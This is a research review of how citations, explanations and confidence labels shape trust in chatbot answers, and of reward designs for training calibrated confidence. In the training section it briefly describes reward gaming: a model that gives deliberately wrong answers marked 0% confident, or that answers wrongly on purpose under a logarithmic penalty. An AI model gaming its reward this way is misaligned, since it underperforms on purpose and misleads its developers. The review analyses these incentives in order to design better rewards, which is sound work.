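
Most readers don't open the sources a chatbot cites, but the sources still affect how much they trust the answer. Links to good pages help people reject some wrong answers. Links also make answers seem more trustworthy in general, which is a problem when the linked pages don't support the answer.

### Links to pages that could correct the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links lead to better decisions. In the experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight of twelve questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had chosen the right one.

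Participants saw answers from "Theta", an invented model whose text came from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links. The answers covered every combination of these features. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| | Answer only | With links | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
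| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. When Theta was wrong, people with links alone still got only 31.8% of the questions right, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because most people would have got the chosen questions wrong anyway.

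People opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a link and 24.2% of those where they didn't. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, opening a link prevented about one mistake in six, but they may have differed because people chose when to click.

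Linked pages don't always state the answer. One set of links for the Brazil question led to pages on the populations of Brazil and South America, so a reader had to find two figures and divide one by the other.

Links also made people surer of their own answers, including the wrong ones. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although more than two-thirds of their answers were still wrong.

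### Why an explanation weakens the benefit

An explanation makes people agree more with both right and wrong answers, so it counteracts the effect of links when the answer is wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer with links raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%, almost as high as for a wrong answer with neither links nor an explanation.

The explanation probably resolves doubts that would otherwise lead readers to open the links. When wrong answers had links, adding an explanation raised people's ratings of how well Theta justified its answer, from 3.9 to 5.4 out of 7. They also wanted to ask a follow-up question less often, in 26% of cases instead of 47%. People opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

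Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when the answer had no explanation and by 6 points when it had one, but the experiment couldn't establish that these effects differ. The evidence that explanations raise agreement is stronger than the evidence that they weaken the effect of links.

Going by the figures in the table, readers of a more accurate chatbot would get more questions right with links and an explanation than with links alone, as long as the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both and 69% with links alone.

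An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Some readers evidently check the figures they are given.

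### Citations as a reason to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured trust rather than decisions. Its 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, found by searching Google for the text of the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

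Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so having any citations at all seems to have mattered much more than the number of them.

After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all these effects look more certain than they are.

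A much larger experiment gives better evidence that bad links can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references made people more likely to trust the answers and more willing to share them. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, had about the same effect as valid ones. But references clearly raised both trust and willingness to share on only three of the nine subjects (inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI).

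Citations may matter less when readers already have strong views. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 liberals and conservatives rated screenshots of chatbot answers to divisive political questions. Including three citations made no clear difference to their trust. On a seven-point scale, participants rated answers that matched their politics about half a point higher for competence and about one point higher for morality than answers that challenged their politics. They rated moderate answers almost as highly as matching ones. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect of citations.

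Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They checked by moving the mouse over a citation number, which revealed the web address. People chose whether to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues think doubt led people to check. Consistent with this, people who had uncovered an irrelevant address didn't trust the next few answers any less. But checking isn't always a sign of doubt, since Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, while spending less time on the results.

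The findings on trust are compatible with the better decisions Kim and colleagues observed. The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to pages that could show Theta was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Random links can't correct an answer this way. Ding and colleagues also didn't score the chatbot's answers as right or wrong, so the extra trust may have been justified in many cases.

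The two studies agree where they measured similar things. In the experiment with Theta, links raised people's rating of how well a wrong answer was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, though they also made people less likely to accept it. Links therefore seem to make an answer look better supported whether or not it is right, while good pages let some readers discover that it is wrong. Because the pages that chatbots cite often don't support the claims, readers who don't open them may think an answer is better supported without getting any help in spotting errors.

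### How often people open sources

Other studies also find that people rarely check sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. For ChatGPT's references, the students' hover rate was about 22% and their click rate about 12%, and no chatbot reached 25% on either measure. Satisfaction scores for most of the chatbots were still generally above 4 out of 5.

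*Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, had a very different result. It put two documents in boxes beside each claim, so participants could read them without leaving the page.

| Study | How people saw the sources | How often they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Three links below the answer | Opened a link in 22–28% of cases |
| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | ChatGPT's own links, with participants thinking aloud | Opened a link in 64% of cases |
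| Ding and colleagues | Numbers that revealed a web address | Revealed an address for 10% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT's own references | About 12% clicks |
| *Show me the evidence* | Two documents inside the page | 64% of people opened both for every claim |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single figure for how often people check. The two rates from Kim and colleagues suggest that the setting matters a lot. In the preliminary study, 16 people talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT, and they may have checked more because they knew researchers were studying how they reached their answers. People using a chatbot alone probably check at closer to the lower rates.

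In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make people feel they needed to check them. When participants did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so those checks added no independent evidence.

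### Evidence on the same screen

The rate in *Show me the evidence* may be high partly because the documents were conveniently placed in the page. The task probably also contributed, because participants were there to assess claims and had up to five minutes for each. They could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Participants lost nothing by choosing more research, so people with a deadline might accept more of the incorrect verdicts.

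Explanations again reduced checking. 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. But here the explanations didn't clearly make participants more likely to use wrong verdicts. They quoted the documents and described how each passage had affected the verdict, which may have made it easier to notice when the AI had misread something.

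The researchers left out the names of the sources to keep familiar names from influencing people. Participants still tried to guess the quality of the sources, and some took statistics as a sign of credibility. A chatbot that shows an excerpt should therefore also name the excerpt's source.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to show evidence. The 162 participants got a set of details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation.

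| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judged the detail correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the detail | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong details caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row is an estimate from the two rows above it and the 30% error rate. The overall differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the kinds of mistakes differed greatly. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right details and more than half of the wrong ones. People with the paragraphs caught most of the wrong details but also rejected more of the right ones.

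This was a hard test for explanations, because the researchers had told the AI to justify each detail, even the wrong ones. But participants had read that a different AI would check whether the detail was correct. An explanation that argued both for and against the detail might have done less harm.

Excerpts can also leave out something important. When the detail was a list or a summary, such as a study's main finding, people judged it most accurately with the full article, though the difference in accuracy between the full article and the paragraphs could be due to chance. A chatbot could show the relevant paragraph first and link to the whole page for readers who need more context.

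Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened enough of the evidence, so their results show how well people use each kind of evidence once they look at it, but don't show how many people would look.

### When doubt doesn't change behaviour

People's behavior can differ from the trust they report. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people rated the AI explanations as no more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the full article. But those who saw the explanations accepted far more of the details the AI had extracted, and they reported more trust in that AI.

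In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch, in which people became more doubtful but didn't act differently. PaperTrail is a tool that splits both a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It matches each claim in the answer to evidence in the papers, marks unsupported claims, and shows what the answer left out. Its provenance statement is much more detailed than an ordinary citation.

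The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited two drafts of about 300 words that an AI had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, which showed the source passage when they clicked on a citation.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
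| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the AI, but they kept about as much of its text as they did with ordinary citations. The small differences in editing and confidence could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more tended to keep more of its draft when they had ordinary citations, but not when they had PaperTrail.

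Time was probably one reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per draft, the software was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One of them doubted that everything was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". Others found the screen cluttered, and the extra detail probably made the tool harder to use, since its usability score was lower. The participants also had little stake in the drafts, whereas a scientist whose name was going on a paper might have acted on the same doubts.

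The editing measure counts how many words changed, not whether the changes improved the text. Someone who corrected only one false figure would seem to have relied on the AI far more than someone who rewrote every sentence but kept that figure. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people fix important errors without affecting the score. Counting the errors in each draft before and after editing would have shown whether this happened.

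## Which helps readers more, a confidence label or a source?

Researchers have mostly tested confidence and sources separately. Warren and colleagues compared them in one experiment with 5,151 people and found only small differences. They also measured what people thought of a chatbot, which is a poor guide to whether people would use its answers well.

### What people want from each

Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight American chatbot users, all under 30, for an hour each. Most wanted to know how confident a chatbot was so they could decide how much to check its answers. The users generally preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them.

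Some interviewees took "confidence" to mean agreement among sources, rather than the chance of being right or proof that the chatbot had already checked. If an answer is marked 85%, someone who takes this as the chance of being right will expect three in 20 such answers to be wrong, and will check the important ones. Someone who takes it as agreement among sources may picture 17 out of 20 pages giving the same answer. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked has little reason to check again. One interviewee took 100% to mean that the answer matched its source exactly. So some readers take a confidence number as a claim about the answer's sources, and that claim is usually false.

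Interviewees valued sources as proof, but one said she probably wouldn't read them if she were in a rush. Some thought one credible source was enough, while others wanted "at least 10 good sources". Interviewees liked designs that showed the relevant excerpt, and many wanted sources beside a confidence rating so they could see what the rating was based on.

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never checked its answers and 14 said they always did. The most common ways to check included searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common, but this doesn't show that people prefer sources, because chatbots often display sources automatically, while users normally have to ask for a rating. When asked directly about confidence, 79%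 of people thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes.

### Labels, percentages and source icons

For the experiment, in June 2025, each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. The answer came with one of six indicators:

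- No indicator.
- A label, "high" or "low" confidence.
- The same information in a more prominent chat bubble.
- A percentage, 85% or 30%.
- Icons of sources.
- Icons of sources, with wording that suggested high or low confidence.

Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether its answer was right. The table lists the differences between indicators that were too large to attribute to chance, measured in standard deviations.

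| First rating | Clear differences between indicators | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | None | |
| Trust | Labels above percentages | 0.13 |
| | Source icons above percentages | 0.16 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | Icons with confidence wording above bubbles | 0.14 |
| Overall impression | Labels above bubbles | 0.13 |
| | Source icons above bubbles | 0.20 |
| | Source icons above percentages | 0.18 |

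These effects are small. A difference of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen person who saw source icons would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a percentage only about 55% of the time. Trust did not clearly differ between labels and source icons, or between either of them and no indicator.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the indicator no longer had a clear effect on trust, and trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations. Indicators can still be useful, because readers need them before they know whether an answer is right.

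### Why more trust isn't better reliance

People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the stated confidence affected people's judgement as much as correctness did. The indicators had about the same effect on right and wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence at random, so the indicators gave no information about whether an answer was right. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the two effects would have added up, and the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points. If the indicators had been reversed, the gap would have almost disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to stated confidence, but not whether accurate confidence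 helps them.

Average trust is also a misleading way to rank the indicators. A good confidence label should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, so average trust might be no higher than with no label. The source icons had no equivalent of "low confidence", which may partly explain why readers trusted them more than percentages.

Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only whether an answer looked better with sources attached. They also had no decision to make and saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's confidence was reliable. Warren and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest that they may explain the small effects.

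Trust fell more when people had seen high confidence than low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots may therefore do better to state their confidence conservatively. But people who saw high confidence may have started with more trust, which left more room for it to fall. Understating confidence also made advice less useful in the experiment with city photos, where percentages that were ten points too low removed around 40% of the benefit.

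### Doubt and sources together

Li and Aral tested links and signs of doubt on answers from Google's AI search, but never both on the same answer. They highlighted a statement in green if Google had probably found similar content, and in orange if it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours described the evidence but looked like a confidence rating. On a seven-point scale, links raised trust by 0.09 points and highlighting lowered it by 0.16. Trust fell even when answers had both green and orange highlighting, though less than when they had only orange. People spent less time on highlighted answers than on plain ones, and more time on answers with links. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it doesn't show whether either feature improved people's judgement.

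An earlier test, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), also found that showing sources raised trust. After seeing factuality scores, people who had noticed errors in the plain answer trusted the model more, while people who had missed the errors trusted it less. The scores may have corrected both groups' trust, but some of the change might have happened without them, because people who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

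In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, every answer had links, and one group also saw a single uncertainty score. Agreement with wrong answers was 52% with links alone and 55% with the score added, while agreement with right answers was 83% and 77%. Both differences are in the wrong direction, but they could be due to chance, and the scores were not calibrated.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) had participants answer trivia questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and each cited a source that either supported the answer or was clearly unrelated. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. If this result holds up, it would be a good reason to combine hedges with sources, because the hedges would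 get people to open sources they usually ignore.

But the study was a pilot with six people and no significance tests, so it allows no conclusion. Sohn and colleagues report that hedges reduced acceptance more when the citation was unrelated, but the difference was only two answers. Acceptance fell by six answers with unrelated citations (from 36 to 30 out of 60) and by four with matching ones (from 38 to 34). The figures also imply that, when people hadn't opened the citation, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated one but only about 62% of those with a matching one. It's hard to see why these rates would differ if people had to open a citation to find out whether it matched.

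### Explanations that name the conflicting evidence

A chatbot could also explain its doubt by citing the evidence behind it. For example, it could write, "I'm 60% sure, because the agency's page gives 48 million but a newer estimate gives 10 million for six pathogens." A reader could then see that the two figures measure different things, which wouldn't be obvious from "60%" or a pair of links alone.

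*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method for explaining why a model is uncertain about a claim. The method finds passages that agree or conflict with the claim or with each other, and has the model explain how they affect its certainty. People rated these explanations as more helpful and informative than ones the model wrote without being shown the passages.

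The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* tested whether explanations of this kind also improve decisions. All participants saw the two documents and a certainty percentage. One group also got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another an explanation of its verdict, and a third no real explanation.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
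| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

People who read about the uncertainty used slightly fewer of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, but the differences could be due to chance.

Some of the explanations were also poor. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, which the AI judged false with 31% certainty. One document was a fact-check headed "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate'" that energy. The explanation correctly treated the headline as evidence against the claim, but also treated the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same headline, as evidence for it. A reader trying to see why the AI was unsure would have found a conflict in the evidence that didn't exist. Some participants called the explanations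 contradictory or hard to understand, so a better model might get better results.

Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the certainty percentage in 31%. Even so, they used 63% of the AI's verdicts when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. The percentage may have influenced people more than they realised. But each claim had its own fixed percentage, so people may also have used the low-certainty verdicts less often because the documents for those claims were less convincing. Everyone saw both a percentage and documents, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

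### Evidence from statistics and health advice

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four larger online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on how the public reacts to uncertainty in official figures. In one, some participants read that Britain had about 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same figure with either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

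Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a sentence like this one lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for ranges around COVID-19 statistics, from a later experiment with 10,519 people.

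The 2020 study also had 1,531 readers rate a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but didn't clearly reduce trust in it. This is some reassurance for developers who worry that honest numbers will drive users away. But the range came from official statistics and showed how far off the figure might be. A chatbot's "70%" implies a 30% chance that its answer is entirely wrong, which may well worry readers more.

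Halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure also didn't clearly change how uncertain people thought it was. Without context, most readers probably can't tell whether 142,000 is a wide range for unemployment. A percentage is easier to judge because readers know it runs from 0 to 100.

In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested labels that rate the evidence behind a claim. In two trials, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic showing how much eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19. Everyone saw the same effect, but some people read that the quality of the evidence was "low" and others that it was "high". In the second trial, some people saw no label.

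Compared with no label, a "low" label reduced trust in the information by 0.25 standard deviations and made eye protection seem less effective, even though the figures were the same. A "high" label made no clear difference. People therefore seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. If the same is true of chatbots, citing "two agency pages" may add little to readers' trust, while citing "one forum post" would reduce it. Readers would then trust a chatbot too much if it left out its weak sources.

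In the first trial, half of the participants saw the word "certainty" instead of "quality". This made no clear difference to their trust, their view of eye protection or their intention to wear it. Readers might therefore treat a chatbot's "low certainty" label for a doubtful answer much like its "low quality" label for weak evidence.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would give people answers from a current model in four versions: the answer alone, with a confidence number, with sources, and with both. It would use the model's real mistakes, at the rate it normally makes them. Many experiments make half the answers wrong, which exaggerates the benefit of anything that makes people more cautious. The sources should be the ones the model cited, including pages that don't support its claims, and people should be able to open them.

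The researchers should also check the model's calibration beforehand on similar questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the accuracy of the signal can matter. Hedges placed on exactly the turns where the model was wrong lowered acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of which fell on errors, lowered acceptance of the errors they marked from 57% to 41%, and of the right turns they marked from 87% to 49%. At those rates, 100 such hedges would stop people from accepting about 11 wrong turns and 12 right ones. The results for the model's own hedges could be due to chance, but they show why a test with perfect hedges can't predict how real ones will perform.

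Finally, the experiment should measure decisions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes a trial that did this with instructions for COVID-19 home tests. With the official instructions, 33% of people failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those given clearer instructions. In a chatbot experiment, participants could choose whether to use an answer, reject it or check it first, and lose money or time whenever they made a mistake or checked an answer.

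Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 85 are right. Its confidence numbers are calibrated, with half of the answers marked 98% and half marked 72%. Using a wrong answer costs 50 minutes. Checking from scratch takes 10 minutes and always reveals an error, while opening a link takes 2. If people always make the choice that costs the least time on average, they would lose this many minutes in total:

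| | If links reveal every error | If links reveal half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 750 | 750 |
| Confidence number | 550 | 550 |
| Sources | 200 | 575 |
| Both | 150 | 500 |

Sources do much better than numbers if the linked pages reveal every error, and slightly worse if they reveal only half. But real readers don't behave as this comparison assumes. Someone who has only the sources and never opens them would lose 750 minutes however good the pages were, and someone who takes "98%" to mean that the chatbot has checked may read "72%" the same way. The experiment would measure how much of the possible saving people achieve.

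A study comparing the two would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in good decisions from 80% with one version to 83% with the other, researchers would need about 2,600 independent decisions for each version. They would need more if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

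## How are models trained and instructed to express uncertainty?

The usual training for reasoning models rewards correct answers regardless of the model's confidence. Researchers have started to reward accurate confidence numbers too, and a developer could reward supported citations or the effect of an answer on its reader. OpenAI publishes instructions on when its models should express doubt.

### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

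In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while answering "I don't know" scores 0. A guess also gets the same score whether the model calls it certain or doubtful.

To make honesty pay, a trainer can have the model state a confidence *c* with each answer and subtract the squared error. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

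*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

which simplifies to

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is the Brier score formula again. Its first part is zero only when *c* = *p*, so stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the number and the outcome, a model could lower its average penalty by exaggerating. The table shows both penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

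| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared penalty adds little for small errors in confidence. Stating 75% when 70% is accurate increases the penalty by only 0.0025 points per question on average, so training gets only a weak signal to correct the error.

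### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

A model trained only to minimize the squared penalty could do so by giving plainly wrong answers with 0% confidence. For example, "Twelve Americans get food poisoning each year, 0% confident" is perfectly calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that two earlier training methods carried this risk because they rewarded only calibration.

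Their own method adds the two rewards together:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (squared error of the confidence number)

If the model states its true probability of being correct, *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always gets a higher average reward, and a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% gets none.

Some other penalties that favour honest numbers would fail here. One is the logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With honest numbers, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate mistake. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)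 attributes the problem to the size of the penalty, which has no upper limit for the logarithm but can't exceed 1 for the squared error.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

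| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model in the middle row was wrong on 37% of the familiar questions and 46% of the unfamiliar ones. Its calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46, the same as if it had given every answer 100% confidence. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, typically 21 percentage points, would still mislead a reader. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several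 contradictory answers to the same question.

The model trained with the combined reward wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which might have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the model trained only on right answers to write a similar analysis. Its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. So most of the improvement came from the reward, and a developer who wants short answers can leave out the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

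### Models that rarely try low numbers

The derivation shows which confidence number gets the highest reward, but a model can learn to give that number only if it sometimes tries it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open-weight models before any training on confidence. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their numbers clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

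Reinforcement learning adjusts each possible number in proportion to how often the model uses it. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a particular number is

how often the model states it × (its average reward − the average reward over all numbers)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 98 times out of 100 and 40% the other two times. Stating 40% gets a much higher reward, but the training signal towards it is only 0.006. If the model stated both numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.076, about 13 times as strong. The most overconfident models therefore learn most slowly from the reward.

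When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell during training, but it got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence mostly moved between a few common values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

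Their remedy was to train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence numbers before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. These targets average 60%, the model's success rate on the question, but are still higher for the right answers.

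Most questions were very easy or very hard, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore picked equal numbers of examples for each target. They trained the model to copy the confidence number in every example, but to copy the reasoning only when the answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its own mistakes.

| | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
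|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 points | 0.72 | 47 points | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 32 points | 0.73 | 52 points | 0.64 |
| Confidence examples only | 14 points | 0.80 | 25 points | 0.61 |
| Combined reward only | 14 points | 0.82 | 31 points | 0.69 |
| Examples, then combined reward | 9 points | 0.86 | 18 points | 0.71 |

The combined reward helped on these tests even without the examples, so the clustering slowed learning but didn't prevent it. The examples also improved calibration and discrimination for four other reinforcement learning methods. But all five methods still had calibration errors of 17 to 19 points on subjects outside mathematics, so a developer would have to train on many subjects or test the confidence numbers separately in each one.

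Wang and colleagues also trained models to use the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of percentages. With the examples and the combined reward, the calibration error in mathematics was 16 points with labels and 9 with percentages. Three labels can't match every probability closely, which is a reason to train with percentages even if the chatbot later shows readers a label.

### An experiment that failed as planned

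Teaching a model to predict how consistently it gets a question right takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and registered the method and success criteria before collecting the test results. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.55, hardly better than chance.

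Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, as planned. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, its AUROC was 0.51 and its accuracy had fallen from 57% to 50%. Under the registered criteria, the project should have stopped at that point.

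Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.77. In a control run with the targets shuffled among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned more than just to vary its numbers. Accuracy again fell to 50%. The drop was almost the same with and without the wrong answers in the training set, so those answers probably weren't the main cause.

The rescued model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the 498 answers it marked 95% and on 22% of the 494 it marked 5%. Its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but the 95% was about 18 points too high and the 5% about 17 points too low. A developer could relabel the two groups "77%" and "22%" for this kind of trivia question. The second attempt was not part of the registered plan, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory. Both this experiment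 and the one by Wang and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples of justified doubt before it can learn to express doubt.

### Rewarding supported citations

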